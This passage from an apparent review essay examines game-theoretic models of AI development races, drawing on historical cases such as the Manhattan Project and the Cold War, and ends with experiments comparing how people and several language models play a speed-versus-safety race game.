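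Teller later had the physicist Emil Konopinski study the problem in more detail at Los Alamos. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report that summarised the work. According to the report, however hot a section of the air became, it would lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions produced it, so the fire would go out. Where the physicists lacked data, they assumed the most dangerous plausible value. The report still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

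Accounts differ on how much doubt remained about whether a bomb could ignite the air by the first test, code-named Trinity, in July 1945. Bethe said that the question was absolutely settled by then and that the danger never crossed his mind on the day. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Teller had privately urged the government to delay, and that he and others stayed worried until the test was over. Teller's letter to Enrico Fermi that October falls between these accounts. He saw no danger that a hydrogen bomb would ignite the air, but thought the risk had been greater at Trinity, when the physicists had to extrapolate further from what they knew.

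Compton may have set a limit on the risk he would accept. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported him as saying that slavery under the Nazis would be better than a chance of ending mankind, and that he had gone ahead because the odds were low enough. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, while other accounts give three in a million. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had been no chance of such a disaster.

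If Buck was right, Compton's enmity was tiny by the model's definition, even though his enemy was Nazi Germany. Suppose he thought the bomb would reduce the chance of a Nazi victory by ten percentage points. If he still refused to accept a risk above three in a million of ending mankind, his enmity was about 0.00003, meaning he treated human extinction as some 30,000 times worse than losing. People who hate their rivals can still have low enmity in this sense if the disaster is human extinction.

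The episode shows that people on a hurried project can still take a safety question seriously. But this precaution caused almost no delay, because a few physicists could do the calculation while everyone else carried on working. It is weak evidence of how the project would have proceeded if the calculation had shown a serious risk, or if settling the question had taken a year of experiments.

### Continuing without a rival

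In late 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found papers showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos around the end of the year, because he had joined only to keep Hitler from having the only bomb. Almost all of his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Trinity test, and the United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities in August.

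In Stafford and colleagues' model, delay is harmful only because a rival might win in the meantime, so a leader that learned its rival had dropped out would slow down. The United States did not slow down, because it was still fighting Japan and saw reasons to avoid delay that were unrelated to a rival's bomb. Ord notes that the project finished two completely different kinds of bomb within three days of each other, probably because of a strict timetable to have them ready before the war ended. The project also employed about a thousandth of the American population at its peak, and stopping it would have meant explaining to Congress why the money had been wasted.

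A project started out of fear of a rival can therefore continue after the fear has gone. A state that began a crash programme in AI for this reason might not slow down on learning that its rival was far behind, especially if by then it had found military uses for the technology or invested heavily in it.

### Accidents and restraint in the Cold War

During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted the kind of risks Stafford and colleagues describe. President Eisenhower secretly allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded and they couldn't reach him. He knew that this increased the danger of "something foolish down the chain of command." Because the decision was secret, it couldn't deter an invasion. Stafford and colleagues conclude that it was meant to improve the chances of winning a war, even though it raised the risk of starting one by accident.

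Keeping missiles ready to launch involved a similar trade-off, making them harder to destroy in a surprise attack but leaving less time to check a warning. In 1979 American computers showed a Soviet missile attack after a training exercise got into the live warning system, and in 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported reflected sunlight as American missiles. Officers recognised both alarms as false before either country launched missiles.

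The same rivals also took precautions, notably permissive action links, locks that prevent the use of a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s and encouraged the Soviet Union to adopt similar controls. A lock could delay a launch in wartime, but an unauthorised launch by either side could have destroyed both, so each superpower had a reason to want the other's weapons locked too.

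In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The ban reduced radioactive fallout, which harmed people everywhere, but it slowed weapons development very little because testing could continue underground. Each side could also detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance. States could accept this kind of restraint even while adding thousands of warheads. The three countries agreed to end underground tests only much later, when they had far less need of them.

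These cases support the idea that states weigh performance against shared danger, and that they accept precautions more readily when they give up little by doing so. They give less support to the model's other results. In most of the cases, the risk came from how states handled weapons they already had, while the model covers the race to deploy a technology first. None clearly shows risk compensation, since it is hard to know whether a superpower would have kept fewer weapons on alert if its locks had been worse.

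The Soviet biological weapons programme is a closer match, because the danger came from developing the technology. Pathogens escaped from Soviet laboratories several times. In 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people (more than 100, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues). Soviet biologists said they put performance before safety largely because the United States might catch up.

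The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, but Soviet officials suspected that the Americans were still working on them in secret. The Soviet Union therefore expanded its own programme, even after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. Like the Americans building the atomic bomb in 1943, Soviet scientists took risks to beat a rival that was no longer in the race. Stafford and colleagues' model can explain why people who believed they had a rival would cut corners, but that mistaken belief caused most of the harm.

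The missile gap was a third such error, which Khrushchev encouraged with his boasts. In all three cases, reliable information about the rival would have removed a reason to hurry. Such information would not have helped if the rival had really been close behind, and none of these governments could tell beforehand whether that was so.

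## Fudenberg and Koh's race with a shared catastrophe: when rivals slow down unaided

Fudenberg and Koh work out when two companies that can watch each other will slow down without a treaty, a regulator or any goodwill between them. The firms in their model care only about profit, so a disaster matters to them only because it would end their profits for good. They choose how fast to develop a technology and can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment, whereas the states in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model choose when to deploy one.

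### Speed, safety and hazard

Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (its maximum). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so two years at full speed add 2. Safety, which represents the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

The hazard is the rate at which a disaster occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet occurred. It is zero while the more capable firm stays at or below the safety level. Once that firm exceeds the level, both firms face the hazard, which may grow as the firm moves further above it. A pause doesn't end the hazard until the safety level catches up, because the systems that exceeded it are still in use.

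A firm's profit is exp(*αA* − *βB*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms gain when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate *r*.

Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two strategy profiles, racing and pacing. In the racing profile, both firms go at full speed in every situation. In the pacing profile, firms that are level with each other and with safety advance at speed *g*, so they never pass the safety level. If they are level with each other but below safety, they race up to it, and if they are a little above it, they pause. A firm that falls behind races to catch up, and the leader makes its best response to that, which is often to wait.

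### What pacing is worth

Suppose that the hazard is a constant *λ* whenever capability is above safety, and that both firms start exactly at the safety level. As a multiple of current yearly profit, the two plans are worth:

racing forever: 1/[*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*]

pacing forever: 1/[*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)]

Racing firms' profits grow at rate *α* − *β*, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. Paced firms' profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), with no hazard. Pacing is worth at least as much if

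*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The left side is the hazard that the firms avoid by pacing, and the right side is the growth they give up.

Let *α* − *β* be 0.2, *g* be 0.5 and *r* be 0.3. The threshold is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5. Racing is worth 6.7 if the hazard is 0.05 and 4 if it is 0.15.

In reality, the hazard would probably rise as capability pulled further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh summarise a rising hazard by its effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the safety level the same value. If that value is *R*, the effective hazard is 1/*R* − (*r* − *α* + *β*).

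With the same numbers, suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.02 for every unit by which capability exceeds safety. If both firms race, that gap grows by half a unit a year, so the hazard reaches 0.05 after five years, 0.10 after ten and 0.20 after twenty. The effective hazard is about 0.05, because the firms discount heavily and give little weight to the later, more dangerous years. They prefer to race, even though racing is certain to end in disaster eventually. With a discount rate of 0.22 instead of 0.3, the effective hazard would be about 0.07.

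### Three regions

Both firms would earn more by pacing, but that alone doesn't make pacing an equilibrium. If one firm could race while its rival kept pacing, it would build up a lead and might earn more than if both paced or both raced, as a lone defector does in the prisoner's dilemma.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model the inequality is sufficient, because each firm sees what the other does and responds at once. If one firm speeds up from a tie, the other does too, so the first never gets more than a tiny lead. It can therefore expect no more than the value of racing, which is less than what it had before it sped up.

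Below the threshold, no strategy by a rival can sustain permanent pacing from a tie at the safety level. A firm that races forever is guaranteed at least the racing payoff, because its rival can't overtake it and a slower rival only raises its payoff.

Racing can also be an equilibrium above the threshold. When a firm slows from full speed to *g*, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*. If its rival also slows, the firm regains (1 − *g*)*β*, because the rival's progress takes less of the firm's profit. A leader whose rival never slows regains nothing, so it slows alone only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*. The last column of the table uses *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 0.2.

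| Effective hazard | Which plans are equilibria | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Only racing | Below 0.10 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Only pacing | Above 0.20 |

The middle region resembles the stag hunt. At a hazard of 0.15, the two firms run no risk if they both pace, but they have a 78 per cent chance of disaster within ten years if they race. Each would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down itself.

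Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a firm that has a small lead and a rival that always races. The leader gets 0.3448 per unit of its current profit if it races from the start, and 0.3396 if it holds at the safety level until its rival catches up and then races. The difference is about 1.5 per cent, so in a case like this a modest reward for restraint might be enough to make the leader slow down.

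### What makes pacing easier

Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms that pace then give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 0.10 and 0.20 to 0.04 and 0.08. Firms facing a hazard of 0.05 could then pace, whereas before they could only race.

A lower hazard has the opposite effect. If researchers cut it from 0.15 to 0.05 without raising the safety level, two firms that had been pacing would start to race, and their chance of disaster within ten years would rise from zero to 39 per cent. This is risk compensation, as in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model. Safety research therefore helps more when it extends the range of harmless AI than when it makes AI beyond that range somewhat less dangerous.

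Firms whose capability has already outrun safety may not pause to let safety catch up, because their profits would stand still while the hazard continued. In the example, two equally advanced firms facing a hazard of 0.15 will pause only if safety needs less than about a year to catch up. At a hazard of 0.25, they will wait up to about two years. If safety needs longer than that, they keep racing, even under the pacing profile. An agreement to pause may therefore be much easier to keep before capability outruns safety than afterwards.

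In part of the middle region, Fudenberg and Koh find a less safe equilibrium in which both firms earn more than by pacing, because they take turns developing beyond the safety level. It requires plans that depend on past behaviour, so it is not a Markov perfect equilibrium. The firms also count only their own lost profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they counted the harm to everyone else.

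### When firms can hide their progress

AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of a speed-up only months later. Fudenberg and Koh model this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Profits and hazard depend on what the firms have deployed, and each firm can't see its rival's new capability until the rival deploys it.

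A firm that secretly races for the length of the lag gains a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag. Its rival then starts racing too but can't close the gap, so the first firm keeps its extra profit until the disaster happens. Pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough to make secret racing unprofitable.

In the example, pacing can survive a lag of up to about three years if the hazard is 0.15, but only about six months if it is 0.11. Near the lower cutoff, pacing is barely better than racing, so even a small stolen lead is worth having. Below that cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is, and at or above the upper cutoff, it can survive any lag.

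Teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model could use knowledge of a rival's capability only to decide how much to cut safety, but firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also use it to detect cheating by that rival. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from letting outside evaluators, such as METR, track and report on their unreleased models.

Evaluators would shorten the lag but might not agree on what counts as cheating. In the model, both firms know exactly where the safety level is. Two real companies might estimate it differently, and the more cautious one could mistake its rival's honest but more optimistic estimate for a broken promise and start to race.

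### Stopping for good

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies a related race in which a firm that stops can never start again. The hazard comes only from developing the technology, so it disappears once both firms have stopped. The firms keep the profits from what they have built.

In this model, rivals who observe each other perfectly stop racing if the hazard eventually outweighs the gain from a further advance. Once it does, a firm that quits knows that its rival will see it quit and will then prefer to quit too, so racing forever is not an equilibrium. An irreversible stop may work better than a pause because the rival doesn't have to wonder whether the firm will start again.

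Rivalry still makes firms stop later. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5, for each unit of technology. A firm whose competitor made no progress would stop after 1.9 units, when the hazard reached 0.43. Two rivals with equal technology could continue for up to 3.5 units, until the hazard reached 0.8.

If firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm that stopped would fall behind, and would still face the hazard from its rival's work until the rival learned that it had stopped.

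Fudenberg and Koh also examine trust by letting each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop, in a setting where both would prefer to stop immediately if the other did. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, firms may either stop immediately or race until disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

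At intermediate levels of trust, faster news about whether a rival has stopped can eliminate the equilibrium in which firms stop early. Each firm loses little by continuing to develop until its rival has confirmed that it has stopped, so each prefers to stop second. The equilibrium returns once news is fast enough, so a partial improvement in monitoring could make matters worse.

### When the disaster cancels out

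Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared disaster does nothing to deter either side, however large it is. Two rivals decide whether to be the first to deploy AGI, which costs *I*. With probability *p* the system is safe and produces a prize *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise a disaster costs each side *D*. The payoffs are:

leader: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

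follower: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *p*)*D*, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares them. If *S* is less than one half, leading is better whenever *V* is more than *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*p*], regardless of *D*. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

For example, let the follower get nothing, *p* be 0.5, *I* be 10 and *V* be 60. If *D* is 100, leading is worth −30 and following −50. If *D* is 1,000, leading is worth −480 and following −500. Leading is better by 20 in both cases.

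A player with no rival would deploy only if it expected to gain, which requires *V* to be above 120 when *D* is 100. Rivals deploy whenever *V* is above 20. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region, because each side rushes to deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so. A larger disaster widens the region, and its upper end rises to 1,020 if *D* is 1,000.

Tan differs from Fudenberg and Koh in assuming that when one competitor holds back, the rival deploys anyway, with the same chance of disaster. He says he differs from Abraham and colleagues at RAND because he treats the rival's acceleration as the default, whereas countries in their model can still choose restraint before the race starts. The payoffs above leave out the case where neither side deploys, which would be worth 0 to each, better than −30.

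Tan draws a comparison with nuclear deterrence, where a state that waits keeps the peace, so the prospect of a more destructive war does make it less willing to strike first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's restraint can likewise keep its rival restrained. Even if the rival never slows, a leader that holds at the safety level gets some safe time until the follower catches up. The size of the danger therefore affects what the firms do.

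The cancellation also requires the chance of a safe outcome to be the same whoever deploys. Tan lets *p* rise with the time spent on safety research, but he compares leading and following at a single moment. Suppose that letting the rival go first delayed deployment long enough to raise *p* from 0.5 to 0.6. With *D* at 100, following would be worth −40, still worse than leading. With *D* at 1,000, following would be worth −400 and leading −480, so a large enough disaster would deter a country from going first.

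Tan relaxes this assumption for a competitor that thinks it is more careful than its rival. If the follower gets nothing, this competitor's advantage from leading increases by *D* times the difference between the two chances of a safe outcome, so it has a stronger reason to go first the more it fears a disaster. If *D* is 100 and it puts its own chance at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4, the advantage increases by 10, enough to cover the whole cost of deployment. By the same formula, a competitor that thought its rival more careful would have a reason to let the rival lead.

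Tan points out that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 as experts were warning of catastrophe. This fits his model, but it would also fit a race in Fudenberg and Koh's lowest region, or one between people who didn't believe the experts. A serious but survivable accident would be a better test. Tan expects such an accident to change little by itself, because it would only raise estimates of *D*. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident that raised the firms' estimate of the hazard past a cutoff could end the race.

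Fudenberg and Koh's model seems to better describe years in which developers release one system after another and can react to each other. Tan's fits the point at which a rival is about to take a final step that would settle the contest. He also expects monitoring to fail at that stage. Monitoring would reassure a leader whose rival was far from deployment, but a follower that saw the leader about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

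Tan proposes two remedies that change the payoffs. One is a deposit that a developer loses if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2*D* to make rivals as cautious as a planner who counted both sides' losses, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much if *D* meant global ruin. The other is to share the prize. With *D* at 100 in the example, the follower would need about 45 per cent of it.

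### Putting numbers on a common pace

Gan estimates how much faster three American labs would develop AI in a race than under a common rule. His model covers the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The main inputs come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which judges that three companies going at full speed would get through this period in 18 months and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan presents his results as an illustration rather than a forecast.

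Gan divides the hazard into two parts. State hazard comes from using a system of a given capability and accumulates each month. Step hazard comes from training a more capable system and accumulates with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both. Slower development leaves more time to learn about safety but also adds months of exposure to state hazard. In his baseline, the extra learning outweighs the extra exposure.

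Each lab has two reasons to hurry besides ordinary impatience. It counts only its own share of the hazard its research creates (a third when there are three labs), which Gan calls the hazard externality. It also competes with the others for a commercial prize, which it is more likely to win if it arrives earlier.

Gan measures the pressure to hurry by how much one more month of delay must reduce the hazard before a lab will accept it. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 per cent a month, of which 0.25 percentage points come from impatience, 0.50 from the hazard externality and 7.5 from the contest. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all the labs to maximise their joint payoff, a reduction of 0.25 per cent would be enough.

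| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

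Capability research almost stops under the unrestricted common rule, making it closer to a long pause than a moderate slowdown. The version with a 12-month limit is easier to imagine as policy, but it leaves a nearly even chance of catastrophe. Neither rule accounts for what customers would gain from earlier AI or what people outside the labs would lose in a disaster.

The contest's share of the gap between 75 and 6 per cent depends on which of the two forces Gan removes first. If he removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap. If he removes the hazard externality first, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 per cent.

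The order of removal matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much relative weight to every private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's share is 69 per cent when the contest is removed first, 20 per cent when it is removed second, and 44 per cent on average.

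Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that figure. The calculation shows how strong the contest would need to be if his other assumptions were right, so these shares are not evidence that commercial rivalry drives real labs.

### Restraint by one lab

If one lab adopts the common pace alone, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. A voluntary pledge by all three would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

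Gan is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint than Fudenberg and Koh, largely because the labs in Gan's model each choose one research share for the whole period. They can't watch for a rival speeding up and then respond, which is what sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Gan may therefore underestimate what companies could achieve through pledges they could verify.

In Gan's model, if labs published all their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace they would choose together, and their average research share would fall to 0.06 per cent. Removing the contest alone would leave it at 0.33 per cent. Gan distinguishes publication from monitoring how much computing power a lab uses for safety, which makes no findings public.

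Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six American technology companies signed in September 2026. He concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and leaves each lab with as much to gain from going faster as before.

The audits could still reduce the risk by making labs do more safety work. Suppose they raised the share of computing power that each lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent. Racing labs would respond by raising their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving less for customers, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the chance would be 4.1 per cent.

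If the audits made safety research more productive instead, the labs would lose 26 to 34 per cent of the benefit by racing faster. The model doesn't cover how well the accord's auditors and oversight committees would do their work. Its result also depends on the labs not using audits to check each other's speed, and Gan notes that the accord doesn't require them to publish the results.

### Where the calibration fails

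Racing labs won't choose a 50 per cent research share at any strength of contest if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, which is plausible. Each month of exposure is then so dangerous that slowing down helps less. If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength and shortens the takeoff to 12 months, the labs race even harder and put 95 per cent of their computing power into capability research.

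The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, because impatience and the hazard externality are then enough to push labs to a 50 per cent share without the contest. It fails too if state hazard makes up more than about 79 per cent of the full-speed total, or if a 12-month pause at the start would still leave a risk above about 49 per cent.

The first two limits lie within the range of current opinion. Gan cites forecasts of the takeoff period with medians from 9 to 18 months, and surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. He argues that the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, because they also cover futures without one.

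## Experiments in which people and language models play an AI race

Most of the models so far assume that competitors work out and make their best choice. In laboratory patent races, people often didn't, but they could choose only how much to invest, not how careful to be. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, gave players a choice between speed and safety. The data supported neither preregistered hypothesis. The findings behind the paper's title come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers ran because the planned tests had found nothing, so they are weaker evidence.

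### The rules of the game

Each player took the role of a company racing against one other. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and the two companies shared the prize if they tied.

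In each round, players also earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

Choosing Unsafe raised the winner's risk of a setback at the end of the race, which would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. For example, with a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40 per cent chance of losing everything. Players who tied faced the same risk, but a loser faced none.

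The table shows what a player could expect to earn if both players stuck to one choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Always Unsafe, rival always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Safe, rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

At 10 per cent, players do slightly better if both always choose Unsafe than if both always choose Safe. At 60 and 90 per cent, the payoffs in the table are those of a stag hunt.

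But players could also mix Safe and Unsafe moves, and a single Unsafe move was enough to win an otherwise Safe race. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that move carried a 10 per cent chance of a setback. If the rival stayed Safe, the player could expect to earn 99.4 instead of 59. Players therefore had a strong incentive to be slightly more reckless than their rivals, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

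### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onward.

Players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time both when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and when it was 90, although the researchers had predicted that they would choose it less often at the higher risk. The researchers also found no significant link between players' attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, and how often they chose Unsafe in the race, though they had predicted an effect.

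The researchers added the 10 per cent version after seeing how people played the other two. Players in that version chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, a difference that was barely statistically significant, and not significant in regressions that accounted for how each race had gone. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, about 69 per cent of players in the 10 per cent version came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version.

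In the exploratory analyses, a player's choice depended most clearly on the rival's previous move. In the fullest regression, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent. The coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so strong a link).

The regression that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance allows each pair of players to have its own general level of Unsafe play, and it gives a coefficient of only 0.28 (p = 0.057). Part of the link may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless throughout, rather than from one player responding to the other.

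The evidence about falling behind is weaker still. In the fullest regression, each step of lead cuts the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), but only after a round in which both players chose Safe. If the regression leaves out each player's opening move, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant. In simpler regressions, which give a lead the same effect whatever the players have just done, leaders are if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence.

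The rules also make it hard to separate a player's position from its habits. Both companies play the same number of rounds, so the one ahead is always the one that has chosen Unsafe more often. Winners chose Unsafe more often than losers for the same reason, so this difference is not evidence about whether recklessness helps companies win outside the game. A real company may lead because it has better researchers or more chips, but no company in the experiment had such an advantage.

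### What the experiment could not test

Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made people more reckless. Players might have chosen Unsafe just as often in a race against the clock. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they varied only the risk and kept the competition the same. Their advice to reduce competitive pressure may be right, but their experiment didn't test it.

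The game also had no disaster that could hurt both players. One player's setback never harmed the other, and a player who expected to lose had nothing to fear from its own Unsafe moves. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because a disaster would end both firms' profits. The experiment is closer to a race between companies whose products might fail than to one between states that might destroy each other.

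The tendency to copy a rival probably carries over to real AI races to some extent, because many experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma have also found it. Copying can spread caution as well as recklessness, since a player who copies a rival's Unsafe choice may also copy a Safe one. But players saw each other's choices after every round, while an AI company can skip a safety test without its rivals noticing. Players also spent only 20 minutes online and played for a few pounds, so their choices are weak evidence of how often a government or a company's board would take such a risk.

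### Strategies that spread by imitation

The experiment's game comes from a model in which nobody calculates an equilibrium. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, imagine a population of developers who race in pairs, compare their earnings and tend to copy whoever earns more. A developer that earns *f*₁ copies one that earns *f*₂ with probability

1/[1 + exp(−*β*(*f*₂ − *f*₁))].

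If *β* is 0, the developer is as likely to copy as not, regardless of earnings. If *β* is large, the developer almost always copies a higher earner and ignores a lower one.

In the model, Unsafe developers move *s* times as fast as Safe ones but lose everything with probability *p*. When the prize is close and far larger than anything developers earn along the way, only the prize matters. Let the prize, divided by the number of rounds a Safe developer needs to reach it, be worth 1. Average earnings per round are then:

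two Safe developers: 1/2 each

two Unsafe developers: (1 − *p*)*s*/2 each

an Unsafe developer against a Safe one: (1 − *p*)*s* for the Unsafe developer and 0 for the Safe one

Developers as a group earn more by being Safe if 1/2 is greater than (1 − *p*)*s*/2, which means that

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Imitation favours Safe only if Safe earns more in a population split evenly between the two. A Safe developer's earnings against the two kinds of rival add up to 1/2, and an Unsafe developer's add up to (1 − *p*)(*s* + *s*/2). Safe therefore spreads if

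*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

These two conditions separate the cases in which regulation helps from those in which it does harm. The table uses *s* = 1.5.

| Chance of disaster | Choice that earns developers more as a group | Choice that spreads | Effect of making everyone choose Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Lowers earnings |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Raises earnings |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | None |

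When five developers race instead of two, the upper limit of the middle region rises from 78 to 94 per cent, because a single careless developer can take the prize from all the careful ones. Regulation is therefore useful over a wider range of risks.

The advice can reverse when the prize is so distant that earnings along the way matter more. Suppose that two developers share 4 units each round, being Safe costs a developer 1 unit, and nobody inspects them. Together, they earn more if both are Unsafe, provided the chance of disaster is below 50 per cent. But once the chance exceeds 25 per cent, developers who start Safe and then copy their rival can displace those who are always Unsafe. When the chance is between 25 and 50 per cent, Han and colleagues recommend encouraging developers to take more risks.

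That recommendation depends on counting only what developers earn. In the model, a disaster costs a careless developer no more than its own earnings, and harm to anyone else is left out. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, argue that the risks of an AI race fall more on individual competitors than the risks of climate change do. This may be true of a faulty product, but a government could not accept a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that might kill thousands of bystanders just because developers would earn more on average.

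Han and colleagues also consider a version in which one developer's disaster wipes out its rival's earnings. The two conditions for a close prize stay the same, because a Safe developer facing an Unsafe one has already lost the prize and has almost nothing left to lose. Losing those earnings is much milder than a catastrophe that takes away a competitor's whole future.

Fernández Domingos and Han adapted the model to their experiment by adding players who start Unsafe and then copy their rival. When imitation is strong, always choosing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, starting Unsafe and then copying does best at 60 per cent, and starting Safe and then copying does best at 90 per cent. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues calculate in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) that players should then choose Unsafe about 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time at these three risk levels. People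 actually chose it 64, 56 and 56 per cent of the time.

The model fits people better if *β* is 0.01 and players switch to a random strategy 5 per cent of the time. At that value of *β*, a player copies someone earning 50 units more just 62 per cent of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han picked these values to match the data, so the fit mainly shows that people's choices were noisy. The fit gives little reason to trust the sharp boundaries between Han and colleagues' regions.

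### Language models as players

Pham and colleagues also had seven language models play the two-player game, with each model controlling both companies. They compared the models' first five rounds with those of 340 people from the earlier experiment.

| Player | Share of Unsafe moves | Best predictor of an Unsafe move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Size of the gap |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
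| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No single factor |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73% to 83% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but in different circumstances. People's choices depended heavily on the rival's last move, while GPT-5.4-nano's hardly did. A similar average rate of Unsafe choices is therefore a poor reason to use a language model in place of human players.

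People's play also varied much more than any one model's. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People produced all eleven, while nearly all of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's into two. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, which is closer than people came to the choices the payoffs favor.

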